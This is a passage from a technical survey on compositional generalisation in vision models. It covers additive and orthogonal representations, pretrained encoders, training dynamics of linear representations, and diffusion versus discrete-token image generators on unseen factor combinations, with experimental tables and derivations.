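| **size 1** | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| **size 2** | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
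| **size 3** | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |
| **size 4** | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |

Adding any vector *s* to the vectors for sizes 1 and 2, and subtracting it from those for colours 1 and 2, leaves all eight seen sums the same but changes the sum for size 1 with colour 3 by *s*. The training data therefore does not determine the sums for any of the eight unseen pairs. A classifier could learn to tell size 1 from size 2, but not whether the difference between the two blocks comes from size or colour.

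What matters is that the seen cells are connected. Moving along rows and columns from one seen cell to another, it must be possible to reach every seen cell from every other. The staggered design satisfies this for any *n*. (The paper's proof counts 2*n* independent equations for it, but there are only 2*n* − 1. The missing one does no harm, because it concerns only a vector that can move from all sizes to all colours without changing any sum.)

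A value does not always need two partners either. A training set with every size in colour 1 and every colour in size 1 has only 2*n* − 1 cells, and most values have a single partner. The set is connected, and any other pair follows from three of its cells: *z*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢ₁ + *z*₁ⱼ − *z*₁₁.

Additional partners still help real networks because their representations are never exactly additive. In the staggered design with eight values and two partners, predicting the most distant pairs requires a chain of seven cells, and each cell's deviation from additivity contributes to the prediction error. With more partners, the chains are shorter, and predictions can be averaged over several of them.

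The proposition also assumes an additive representation, but the networks trained from scratch formed one only after seeing most pairs. In practice, it is therefore useful for encoders that may have learned this structure elsewhere.

### Pretrained encoders

Uselis and colleagues tested this on frozen encoders trained on large image collections: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, two versions of DINO, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. They estimated the vectors for each label from pairs in which each value appeared with two partners, then used these vectors to classify unseen pairs.

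No encoder was perfect, but on every dataset the best one exceeded 90% for at least one label. CLIP did best on colours, and the larger DINO model did best on shape, size and orientation. On MPI3D, all encoders were nearly perfect on colour and worse on shape.

They also trained ordinary probes on the frozen representations. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs in FunnySprites, first for a linear probe and then for a small network with two hidden layers:

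| Encoder | 25% of pairs seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| vision transformer, DINO | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| vision transformer, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Every encoder improved as the probe saw more pairs, so pretraining did not remove the need for varied combinations. The small network usually did better than the linear probe, so some of the information about the labels was not linearly decodable.

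Across the datasets, pretrained encoders did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues had found the opposite when they updated all of the pretrained weights. Schott and colleagues got worse results when they trained only the last layer, but they used older encoders trained on ImageNet, and the table suggests the choice of encoder matters.

### Three requirements and what follows from them

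The 2025 proposition shows that an additive representation is enough for generalisation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked the reverse question of what a representation must look like if generalisation succeeds. They consider a frozen encoder and a linear classifier for each factor, trained on some of the combinations. They set three requirements:

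- *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, some region of the representation space gets exactly those labels. Otherwise the classifiers could never output that combination.
- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the classifiers are correct on all combinations.
- *Stability*: whichever permitted set the classifiers were trained on, they assign the same probabilities to every image.

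The main result covers *m* factors with two values each and classifiers trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It holds under either of two rules for the training set. The first permits any set of 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the grid. The second permits sets made up of one combination and the *m* others that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, the training set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second.

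If all three requirements hold, the representation must be additive, and changes to different factors must shift it in *orthogonal* directions, meaning at right angles to each other. For example, the shift from changing red to blue must be at a right angle to the shift from changing cube to sphere.

The proof is easiest to follow for the second rule:

1. When a boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest possible distance to the nearest training points on both sides, known as the *maximum-margin* boundary.
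2. In each permitted set, exactly one image differs from all the others in a given factor, such as one sphere among cubes. As the only point on its side, this image determines how far away the boundary lies.
3. Every image is the odd one out in some permitted set. Because of stability, the boundary is the same for all these sets, so all images must lie at the same distance from it.
4. The shortest way across the boundary then leads from each image to its own counterfactual, for example from a red sphere to the red cube. Changing shape therefore always shifts the representation by the same vector, which makes it additive.
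5. Changing colour leaves the distance to the shape boundary unchanged, so the colour shift runs parallel to that boundary and at a right angle to the shape shift.

Conversely, if a representation of two-valued factors is additive and its shifts are orthogonal, standard training on any permitted set gives the same correct classifiers. The number 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 1 comes from this part of the argument. For each factor, the grid splits into 2ᵐ⁻¹ counterfactual pairs, so any set of more than 2ᵐ⁻¹ combinations must contain at least one complete pair, and one pair is enough to determine the boundary.

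### How strong the stability requirement is

For example, suppose the two factors are colour and shape, and a two-dimensional representation places the red cube at (0, 0) and the blue cube at (2, 0). The table lists three possible positions for the spheres. All three layouts are exactly additive, but only the first is orthogonal.

| Red sphere | Blue sphere | Shape classifier trained without the red sphere |
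|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | calls it a sphere, with a horizontal boundary |
| (0.2, 1) | (2.2, 1) | calls it a sphere, with a tilted boundary |
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | calls it a cube |

In the last row, the nearest points of the two classes are the blue cube at (2, 0) and the blue sphere at (4, 1). The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between them, at 2*x* + *y* = 6.5. For the red sphere, 2*x* + *y* is only 5, so it falls on the cubes' side. The additive formula gives its correct position, (4, 1) − (2, 0) + (0, 0) = (2, 1). An additive representation is therefore enough for someone who solves for the vectors, as in the 2025 proposition, but not always for a classifier trained in the usual way.

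The middle row satisfies transferability, because training on any three of the four images gives correct answers for both shape and colour. It violates only stability, because the boundary tilts when the red sphere is missing but is horizontal when the blue sphere is missing. Correct answers on every combination therefore do not require exact orthogonality, which is necessary only if the classifiers must also be identical whichever image is missing.

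Stability is a very strong requirement. With three factors of two values each, there are 56 sets of five combinations, and probes trained on each set would have to produce the same probabilities for every possible image. Probes trained on real data never agree exactly. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also construct examples without stability in which linear classifiers are correct on every combination, although the R² for additivity is only 0.32. In some of these examples, the points lie so close to the decision boundaries that a tiny disturbance would change the classifier's answer, which stability rules out.

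The "requires" in the paper's title therefore depends on a definition of compositional generalisation that includes stability. The more modest conclusion is that classifiers need a representation close to this ideal if their answers are to barely depend on which combinations they were trained on. The result also applies to classifiers that are retrained while the encoder stays fixed. In practice, the encoder was also trained on a limited set of combinations, and the theory does not cover how that affects it.

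### How many dimensions the factors need

Divisibility requires that linear classifiers can recognise every combination of values that the *m* factors can take. This requirement alone means that the representation must have at least *m* dimensions.

For instance, three factors with two values each give eight combinations, and the classifiers have three boundaries. In a plane, three straight lines create at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. Three dimensions are enough, with one coordinate per factor. The minimum does not depend on the number of values per factor, because a single coordinate can represent many sizes in order. The six factors of Shapes3D therefore need at least six dimensions.

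Training does not always find such a compact solution. Uselis and colleagues optimised representations directly, without images, and recorded the smallest number of dimensions that gave 99% accuracy. Ordinary cross-entropy needed close to *m* dimensions, while a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question typically needed about 2*m*.

The minimum rises to 1 + *m*(*n* − 1) dimensions under the stricter requirement that each classifier give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. For two factors with eight values each, this raises the minimum from 2 to 15, the number the 2025 proposition assumes.

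### How close pretrained encoders come

Uselis and colleagues measured both properties in nearly thirty pretrained encoders, including several versions of CLIP and DINO, on PUG, MPI3D and a coloured version of dSprites. To calculate R², they first reduced each representation to the part that linear probes for the factors use. They then rescaled it so that all directions had equal variance, because otherwise a single dominant direction can produce a high R². They measured orthogonality on the original representations.

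| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| R² for additivity | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset |
| similarity of directions for different factors (0 = orthogonal) | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The encoders come closer to orthogonality than to additivity. A similarity of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, but a sum of one vector per factor value explains only about half of the variance (R²). On the dataset where the random network reached 0.42, the trained encoders did only modestly better. These R² values are not comparable with the 0.8 from 2025, which was measured without rescaling on networks trained on two labels.

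Encoders with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This held on all three datasets and for probes trained on 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although the trend flattened where nearly all encoders had near-perfect accuracy. The correlation fits the theory but does not show that additivity causes the better accuracy, because better training could improve both.

The vectors for ordered factors occupied few dimensions. In one version of CLIP, the six sizes in dSprites lay almost on a straight line. Orientations typically formed a smooth curve in two dimensions. The 2025 proposition assumes that the vectors are independent of one another, which requires more dimensions. Vectors on a line are not independent, but linear classifiers can still separate them, so the assumption is stricter than necessary.

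### How the directions form during training

A theory of what a perfect representation looks like does not explain whether training will produce one. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how the representation changes over the course of training, for two factors with two values each. They compare the direction from circle to square among red objects with the same direction among blue objects:

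*v*(red) = average of red squares − average of red circles

*v*(blue) = average of blue squares − average of blue circles

Their alignment score α, which they call "abstraction", is the cosine of the angle between the shape directions in the two colours. In an additive representation, changing the shape has the same effect in both colours, so α = 1. A score of 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and a negative score means they partly oppose each other. The score does not measure whether the shape direction is orthogonal to the colour direction.

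Alignment affects how well a probe transfers. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using red objects only and then has to classify blue ones. If the blue scores are roughly Gaussian, its error rate is about

Φ(−*r*α)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and *r* is half the distance between blue squares and blue circles, measured in standard deviations of the probe's scores. At *r* = 2, the error is 2.3% for α = 1, 11.5% for α = 0.6 and 50% for α = 0. At *r* = 4, it is only 0.8% for α = 0.6.

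To see what lowers α, code square and circle as *s* = +1 and −1, and red and blue as *c* = +1 and −1. The average representation of each combination is then

*g*₀ + *s g*_S + *c g*_C + *sc g*_SC

The first three terms are additive. The last is an interaction, which gives shape a different effect in each colour. If *g*_S and *g*_SC are orthogonal, as the theory assumes, and ν is the squared length of *g*_SC divided by that of *g*_S, then

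α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

An interaction a quarter as strong as the shape component (ν = 0.25) gives α = 0.6.

Yang and colleagues solved the training process exactly for a *linear* network, one that only multiplies its input by matrices. They assumed that the output layer is always optimal for the current representation. The strength λ of each component then grows at the rate

dλ/d*t* = 2γλ*xy* / (1 + γλ)²

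where *x* and *y* are the strengths of the same component in the inputs and in the training targets, and γ is a constant that depends on the regularisation. At first λ is small and grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to *xy*. Once λ is large, growth slows and λ becomes proportional to √(*xy*). The final alignment follows from this square root:

α_final = (1 − √(ν_in ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_target))

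If the interaction is 25% as strong as shape in the inputs (ν_in = 0.25) and 4% as strong in the targets (ν_target = 0.04), then √0.01 = 0.1 and the final alignment is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82, between the inputs' 0.60 and the targets' 0.92. Additional layers bring the final alignment closer to that of the targets; with three hidden layers, it would be 0.88. If the targets are separate yes-or-no labels for shape and colour, they contain no interaction, and the final alignment is 1.

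The growth equation also explains why alignment can rise and then fall. When shape is the stronger component, it grows first and alignment increases. Later its growth slows and the interaction catches up, which lowers alignment to its final value. Smaller initial weights make the peak higher and longer-lasting. With very small initial weights, alignment can stay near 1 for so long that it appears permanent.

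Alignment behaved similarly in a convolutional network trained on Shapes3D, where it rose, fell and levelled off well below 1. In another experiment, small ResNets learned a task with two shapes and two colours from 1,000 images of each combination, in which floor, wall, size and viewing angle varied. Over 20 random seeds, maximum alignment was lower with larger initial weights. Final alignment was higher in deeper networks and in later layers, as the linear theory predicts.

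The linear theory does not fully describe such networks, because they apply a nonlinear function after most layers. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Yang and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, ReLU never increases a positive alignment and generally weakens it. ReLU also makes the final alignment depend more on the inputs, so even targets without any interaction no longer guarantee an alignment of 1. Yang and colleagues found the same weakening in DINOv3, a recent version of DINO, on Shapes3D images. When they removed the nonlinear function from the block just before a layer, the alignment for shape in that layer rose or stayed the same.

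The ResNets saw all four combinations of shape and colour, so missing combinations cannot explain why their alignment was imperfect. This is consistent with the result of Uselis and colleagues, who derived what a representation must look like if classifiers trained on it are to generalise perfectly and identically. Ordinary training does not directly reward that structure, and alignment can stop short of perfect or even fall after a peak. The probe formula shows why such a network may still generalise well. If squares and circles are far enough apart, a classifier makes few errors at an alignment of 0.6, although it would change somewhat depending on which combinations it was trained on.

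## Image generators asked for unseen combinations

Most networks in the previous sections received an image and had to identify its factors. An image generator instead receives factor values, such as "large, purple, sphere", and has to draw a matching image. Researchers call these values the *condition*. Montero and colleagues' decoders failed to draw combinations left out of training even when they received the true factor values, but newer generators often succeed.

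Many of the newer generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. They learn this by predicting the noise added to a training image, given the noisy image and the condition.

### Scoring a drawing

A condition usually leaves some details unspecified, such as the object's position, so many images can be correct. Comparing pixels with a single true image would penalise correct images that differ from it. Researchers instead train one classifier per factor to recognise that factor's value in the generated image. They call these classifiers probes, although they take images as input rather than a frozen representation. A generated image counts as correct if every probe predicts the requested value.

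The probes also have to work on new combinations, where classifiers trained on only part of a grid often fail. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, therefore trained their probes on the whole grid, including the combinations they withheld from the generator. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe probes trained on the generator's training data, which is riskier.

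Both groups used a grid of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, and trained on four of the eight combinations. They sorted the other four by distance, the number of factor values that differ from the nearest training combination.

| Combinations | Distance from training |
|---|---|
| large red circle, large red triangle, large blue circle, small red circle | 0 (training) |
| large blue triangle, small red triangle, small blue circle | 1 (level 1) |
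| small blue triangle | 2 (level 2) |

(Okawa and colleagues' paper lists the small training circle as blue in one place, but the rest of the paper is consistent with red.) Training contains no blue triangles, small triangles or small blue objects. Each level-1 combination includes one of these unseen pairs of attributes, and the small blue triangle includes all three.

### Why accuracy behaves like a product

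Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels and had it draw 50 images of each combination after every pass through the data. It learned the training combinations first. At about the 20th pass it began to draw blue objects at level 1, and at about the 40th it could suddenly draw the small blue triangle.

They explain the suddenness by the way the factors combine. As with exact match, all three have to be right, so if the errors are independent, the accuracy on the combination is the product of the three accuracies:

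- at 0.5 per factor, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125
- at 0.9 per factor, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Accuracy on the combination has risen almost sixfold, although the average accuracy per factor has less than doubled. Steady progress on each factor can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

A simple model extends this to training time. Suppose a network needs *n* separate abilities and has a probability *p* of acquiring each one at every step. The probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

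*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05, the network reaches a 90% chance of having one ability after 45 steps, three abilities after 66 and ten after 89. Combinations of more factors therefore take longer to learn, but the delay grows only slowly with the number of factors.

Multiplication only partly explains the jump in the experiment. The model got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass, but it kept drawing in red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. A product can't be larger than its smallest term, so the score for the small blue triangle stayed low until colour improved, and that late improvement accounts for much of the jump.

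The choice of training combinations also mattered. In another run, the model was trained on a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and only one small object, a blue triangle. When asked for small circles, it drew small triangles. If each factor made a fixed, separate contribution, these four combinations would have been enough to work out the other four, so the model had not learned such a rule. Further training with one of the missing combinations did not correct the error. When that combination was a small circle, the model lost some of what it had learned before.

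Okawa and colleagues also mirrored both designs by swapping which values appeared in training, and the results show that distance alone does not predict success. One mirrored version of the difficult design succeeded, and one of the easy design failed, again producing triangles instead of small circles.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, asked what decides which factor a generator learns first. They trained on large red, large blue and small red circles and tested on small blue ones. Their explanation is the *concept signal*, which measures how strongly the image changes when one factor changes. With *g* as the renderer and *y*ᵢ as factor *i*, it is

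σᵢ = |∂*g*(*y*) / ∂*y*ᵢ|

The researchers increased the colour signal by making red and blue more different, and the size signal by making the large and small circles more different. In both cases, the model learned that factor in fewer steps.

When prompted for a small blue circle early in training, the model generated images close to a combination in its training data. These were small red circles if size had the stronger signal and large blue circles if colour did. Later in training, the images shifted quite abruptly towards small blue circles.

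At about the time of this turn, the model could already draw small blue circles, but ordinary conditions did not yet produce them reliably. Park and colleagues used two other ways of getting them:

- *Overprompting* asks for a more extreme value. If blue in training had red, green and blue amounts of about (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the researchers asked for (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).
- A *latent intervention* changes the vector that the network computes from the condition, adding some of the direction for "blue" and subtracting some of the direction for "large".

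Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary conditions, some runs succeeded at about 8,000 steps and others never did. The researchers then took the part of the network that processes the condition from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier versions of the same network. With this change, ordinary conditions also worked from about 6,000 steps, so later training seems mainly to connect the condition to an ability the network already has.

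For each method, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the best, which favours the interventions. But none of the strengths worked before the turn, so the search alone can't explain the result. Overprompting also differs slightly from the ordinary condition because its prompt specifies a stronger blue.

Incomplete labels delayed learning further. In a version with circles and triangles, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some labels for red triangles. As they changed more labels, the model increasingly treated red as part of being a triangle, and the triangles it generated when asked for blue ones shifted from blue to purple to red. With half the labels changed, ordinary conditions still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting worked after about 1,000.

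The largest gap appeared on the CelebA photographs, where the withheld combination was women with hats. The model did not generate this combination from ordinary conditions within two million training steps, but it did with latent interventions from about 500,000 steps. A generator's failure to produce a requested image is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability to do so.

### From DiT to MaskGIT, one choice at a time

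Okawa, Park and their colleagues studied only diffusion models. Farid and colleagues compared diffusion models with generators that predict discrete codes, much as a language model predicts words. Their main examples were DiT, a diffusion model built from a transformer, and MaskGIT, which predicts codes.

DiT and MaskGIT both work on a compressed image from a *tokenizer*, a separately trained autoencoder that turns the image into a grid of vectors. A discrete tokenizer also replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so a code number can stand for each part of the image. DiT removes noise from the vectors. MaskGIT learns to predict hidden code numbers from the rest, choosing each from the list as a classifier would.

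DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways at once, so Farid and colleagues added two existing models that lie between them:

| Model | Hides parts of the image in training | What it predicts | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | no | continuous vectors | diffusion |
| MAR | yes | continuous vectors | diffusion |
| GIVT | yes | continuous vectors | likelihood under a mixture of Gaussians |
| MaskGIT | yes | code numbers | classification |

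They first trained DiT with a continuous and a discrete tokenizer. It learned to draw the unseen combinations with both, gradually with the continuous tokenizer and more abruptly with the discrete one. In the discrete case, DiT received the vectors from just before the rounding step, so this test mostly concerns how the tokenizer was trained. A test on video used the code numbers instead, converted back into vectors, and gave the same result.

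MAR also generalised well, which rules out masking as the cause of MaskGIT's difficulties. GIVT did somewhat worse than MAR but far better than MaskGIT, so the large drop came with the change from GIVT's continuous predictions to MaskGIT's discrete ones.

Another pair of models, which draw an image one part at a time in a fixed order, showed the same difference. These are the percentages of correct drawings on the small grid:

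| Model | Prediction | Training combinations | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | continuous | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| MaskGIT | discrete | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| one part at a time | continuous | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| one part at a time | discrete | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |

Picking one of the eight combinations at random would be correct 12.5% of the time, so MaskGIT must have systematically replaced the small blue triangle with something else. Farid and colleagues varied the model's learning rate, depth, batch size and training time, and it failed at level 2 in every setting.

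However, a model that predicts code numbers also receives them as input, so the step from GIVT to MaskGIT changes both input and output, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Farid and colleagues suspect that a continuous loss makes it easier to keep the factors separate inside the network, but they have not confirmed this.

### The test on Shapes3D

For Shapes3D, Farid and colleagues used all ten object colours, all eight sizes and three of the four shapes, which gives 240 combinations. They divided each factor's values into common and rare. The rare values were indigo, purple and pink for colour, the sphere for shape, and the two largest sizes. Training included all 190 combinations with at most one rare value, leaving 44 with two (level 1) and six with three (level 2). This is the same construction as Camposampiero and colleagues' orthotopic split at *c* = 1.

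DiT drew all of them correctly, including purple spheres, which pair shape and colour as the purple pills did. MaskGIT scored 94 to 97% on the training combinations, but 79%, 63% and 59% on the three kinds of level-1 combinations and 30% on level-2 combinations.

A level-2 combination contains all three new pairs, and multiplying the three level-1 accuracies gives 29%, surprisingly close to the measured level-2 accuracy. But the same calculation predicts up to 14% for MaskGIT on the small grid, where the model scored only 0.7%, so failures on different pairs are not always independent.

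### What the condition has to contain

DiT's success depended on complete information about the factors. In the experiments so far, its condition gave the exact hue and size. When Farid and colleagues replaced these with two-way labels such as "red" or "blue", some runs failed on unseen combinations. Several combinations also failed when the researchers dropped each factor from the condition 10% of the time during training, which left about 27% of the training images without at least one of the three factors. Making both changes had the worst effect. In all these tests, the condition included all three factors when the model generated images.

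Text descriptions lose information in both ways, because "large" covers many sizes and a caption rarely mentions everything. DiT's accuracy at level 2 fell from 96.9% to 48.4% with complete text descriptions and to 1.6% with partial ones. Accuracy on the training combinations also fell, from 97.3% to about 75%, so part of the loss comes from a general difficulty in following the text. The drop to 1.6% is specific to new combinations and agrees with Park and colleagues' results on missing colour words.

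### Adding a continuous objective to MaskGIT

If discrete predictions are the problem, an additional continuous one might help. Farid and colleagues tested this with a *Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (JEPA), in which a network predicts the representation of one part of an image from the representation of another. They applied it to MaskGIT's intermediate layers and trained on the sum

*L* = *L*_MaskGIT + λ*L*_JEPA

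where *L*_JEPA is the squared error of the predicted vectors and λ = 0.6. MaskGIT still output code numbers, but it now drew unseen combinations clearly better, though not as well as DiT.

The factors also became more separate inside the network. The researchers switched off the neurons most important for colour. With JEPA, accuracy at level 2 fell by 38 percentage points on pairs of combinations that differed in colour and by 5 points on pairs that differed in shape. Without JEPA, it fell by 18 and 15 points, so the same neurons were used for both factors.

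### Faces and video

On CelebA, the factors were gender, smile and hair colour. For 100 generated images of the level-2 combination, Farid and colleagues checked whether the most similar real photographs showed the same combination. Using the five nearest photographs, they found a match 36% of the time for DiT, 16% for MaskGIT and 27% for MaskGIT with JEPA. Using only the nearest photograph, the figures were 27%, 21% and 31%, but these differences are too small to rank the models with 100 images.

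A simulated video dataset of moving cubes and spheres gave the same ranking of DiT and MaskGIT. The hardest test used driving videos from Tokyo, and the training data excluded right turns by day and left turns at night. The models had to continue a video from seven frames, without labels for the time of day or the direction of the turn. The nearest real clip showed the correct new combination for 47% and 43% of the diffusion model's videos, compared with 18% and 14% of the discrete model's, which is close to the 17% expected by chance.

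### Where diffusion models still fail

Continuous prediction is not enough if training covers too few combinations. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small DiTs on simple shapes and scored them by fixed rules instead of probes, for example by calculating a circle's radius from its area. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations for the first and second factor of each pair:

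| Factors | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour / shape | 95 / 93 | 96 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
| position / shape | 98 / 13 | 100 / 55 | 100 / 100 |
| size / shape | 26 / 34 | 51 / 83 | 72 / 94 |
| colour / number of objects | 80 / 38 | 96 / 38 | 100 / 97 |
| shape / number of objects | 13 / 70 | 14 / 84 | 10 / 46 |

Accuracy improved for most pairs of factors as training covered more combinations. More images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain, as Uselis and colleagues had found for classifiers. For colour and shape, accuracy again depended on the number of partners, rising from about 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average to 100% with six or more. Accuracy for shape and number never improved, partly because the model drew touching objects, which the scoring rule counted as one.

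Values outside the training range were harder. After training on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, the model reliably drew circles with radii up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Compressing the images with a tokenizer lowered accuracy on unseen sizes from 52% to 7%, although part of the drop came from dividing the image into fewer pieces. The finding that the tokenizer makes little difference may therefore hold only for new combinations, not for new values.

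Generators asked for an unfamiliar value of one factor usually got only that factor wrong. Schott and colleagues saw the same modular behaviour in supervised networks. Position was an exception, because accuracy on familiar sizes fell from almost 100% to 9% when Sethi and colleagues asked for a position outside the training range.

Unseen combinations are also difficult for image generators when scenes contain several objects. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. The more of the 100 colour pairs they withheld from training, the less accurately the models drew the withheld pairs. Combining colour with the number of objects was harder, and combining colour with the angle between two objects was hardest. Mistakes in colour and number were usually near misses,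 such as one object too many, but mistakes in angle had no clear pattern. Jeong and colleagues argue that earlier models succeeded in large part because they handled single objects and continuous conditions, which cover the possible combinations more densely.

### Local rules as an explanation

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) proposes a reason why a diffusion model can generate combinations absent from its training data. At each step, the model estimates a *score*, the direction to change each pixel to make the image more probable. Bradley suggests that the score at a pixel may depend only on a few other pixels and on the part of the condition that concerns them.

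Suppose condition *c*₁ controls only the pixels in region *x*₁, and *c*₂ only those in a separate region *x*₂. Leaving out the background, the probability of the image is then

*p*(*x* | *c*₁, *c*₂) = *p*(*x*₁ | *c*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *c*₂)

The score is the derivative of the log probability density, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The second term does not depend on the pixels in *x*₁, so the score at those pixels depends only on *x*₁ and *c*₁. Bradley proves that the converse also holds. A model that has learned the correct rule for each region can apply them together, even if the two conditions never occurred together in training.

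Bradley tested this with scenes of one to three objects whose positions formed the condition, and then asked for more objects. All the models had the same training images:

| How the condition gives positions | Most objects drawn reliably |
|---|---|
| a grid marking every object | 7 |
| a grid marking one object at random | 2 |
| a list of all positions | 3 |
| a grid marking one object, with local rules built in | 9 |
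| a list of all positions, with local rules built in | 9 |

In measurements, the first model's score depended mainly on nearby positions in the condition, but the second and third models' scores did not. The last two rows are stronger evidence, because building the local rules into failing designs made them succeed.

This explains new arrangements of separate objects better than it explains a new colour for a single shape, because shape and colour affect the same pixels and the two regions in the formula would overlap. Bradley suggests that the same separation may exist in the network's internal features, where the theory predicts that different concepts shift the features in orthogonal directions, as in the additive representations of the previous section. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, the average similarity between concepts of different kinds, such as animals and art styles, was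 0.27 to 0.33, where 0 would be orthogonal. Concepts of the same kind were 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar, but this ratio was already 1.42 in the pixels, so the internal features separated the concepts only slightly better than the images did.

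## How far the findings carry over to natural images

Most results so far come from small images of one object against a plain background. Farid and colleagues also tested their generators on faces and driving videos, and Dittadi and colleagues tested their predictors on photographs of a real robot. Ordinary photographs differ from factor grids in several ways at once, and each difference casts doubt on different conclusions.

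| In the classic factor datasets | In natural images | Conclusions most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| three to seven factors | far more, in unknown number | estimates of how many combinations training must cover |
| one object | many objects, which can hide one another | success at recognising or drawing new combinations |
| usually 64 × 64 pixels, no clutter | high resolution, busy backgrounds | near-perfect scores on Shapes3D, and the ranking of shortcuts |
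| independent factors | correlated factors | the benefit of penalties such as FactorVAE's |
| nearly every combination possible | some combinations impossible | methods that assume a full grid, such as that of Roth and colleagues |
| a complete list of factors | no complete list | disentanglement scores and exact counterfactuals |

The more factors images vary in, the harder it is for a training set to cover their combinations. Networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch became reliable on most datasets only after seeing more than three quarters of all pairs of values. No collection of photographs comes near that coverage. With 1,000 kinds of object and 1,000 properties, three quarters would be 750,000 pairs, and a third factor of the same size would raise the number of possible combinations to a billion.

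Plain backgrounds are mainly a reason to doubt that good results will carry over to natural images. Schott and colleagues suggest that networks do well on Shapes3D because each colour has a fixed place in the image. If so, the same networks may do badly on a street scene, where they first have to find the object. Low resolution may also affect which shortcut a network relies on. Images of 64 × 64 pixels show little fine texture, so the tendency to rely on colour in coloured dSprites may not hold for large photographs.

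Without a complete list of factors, a researcher cannot be sure that a combination is new to the network. Removing every photograph labelled "red car" from the training set, for example, may still leave a red car in the background of a wedding picture.

### How few combinations web data contains

LAION-400M is a collection of 400 million images with captions from the web. Uselis and colleagues made a table of nouns and adjectives and marked each pair that occurs together in the captions. Most of the cells are empty, even though the individual words are common. The captions rarely or never contain some plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

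A combination can be missing from the table of captions but present in the images, because people mention only a few properties of what they photograph. The web may contain many tiny seats whose captions do not call them tiny, although a model that learns from captions gets no label marking those seats as tiny either. A cell can also be empty because the combination makes no sense, such as "electric cheese". The data does not distinguish these cells from the ones that photographers happened to miss, whereas in Shapes3D a researcher removed every missing cell on purpose.

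Sparse data would be less of a problem for an encoder with an additive representation, because a small, connected set of pairs would determine the rest. But networks trained from scratch formed such representations only after seeing most of the pairs, and the representations of pretrained encoders have been only partly additive.

### From a simulation to the real scene

MPI3D contains simple renderings, realistic renderings and photographs of the same scenes, so it can be used to study the effect of visual realism by itself. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, which introduced the dataset, trained six kinds of VAE on each of the three versions, with five settings and three random seeds for each kind, for a total of 270 networks. All the images were 64 × 64 pixels, so the comparison does not measure the effect of resolution.

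The networks reconstructed the photographs least accurately and the simple renderings most accurately. Gondal and colleagues measured the mutual information gap on the photographs for encoders trained on renderings. All six methods did clearly worse than when they were trained and tested on the same version, even when the training renderings were realistic. Small effects of real cameras and surfaces, such as colour fringes and reflections, may be enough to disrupt an encoder trained without them.

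The choice of method carried over from simulation to photographs much better than the trained networks did. Gondal and colleagues picked the method and setting with the best score in simulation, trained a network with them on the photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen network. The network did better than the random one 72% of the time when the choice was based on realistic renderings and 78% when it was based on simple ones, against 50% by chance. In the earlier experiment by Locatello and colleagues, settings chosen on one dataset and used on another did better than random only 55 to 59% of the time. A simulation therefore seems useful for choosing a method when it shows the same scene as the real images, even if it is crude.

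### The same methods on factor grids and natural images

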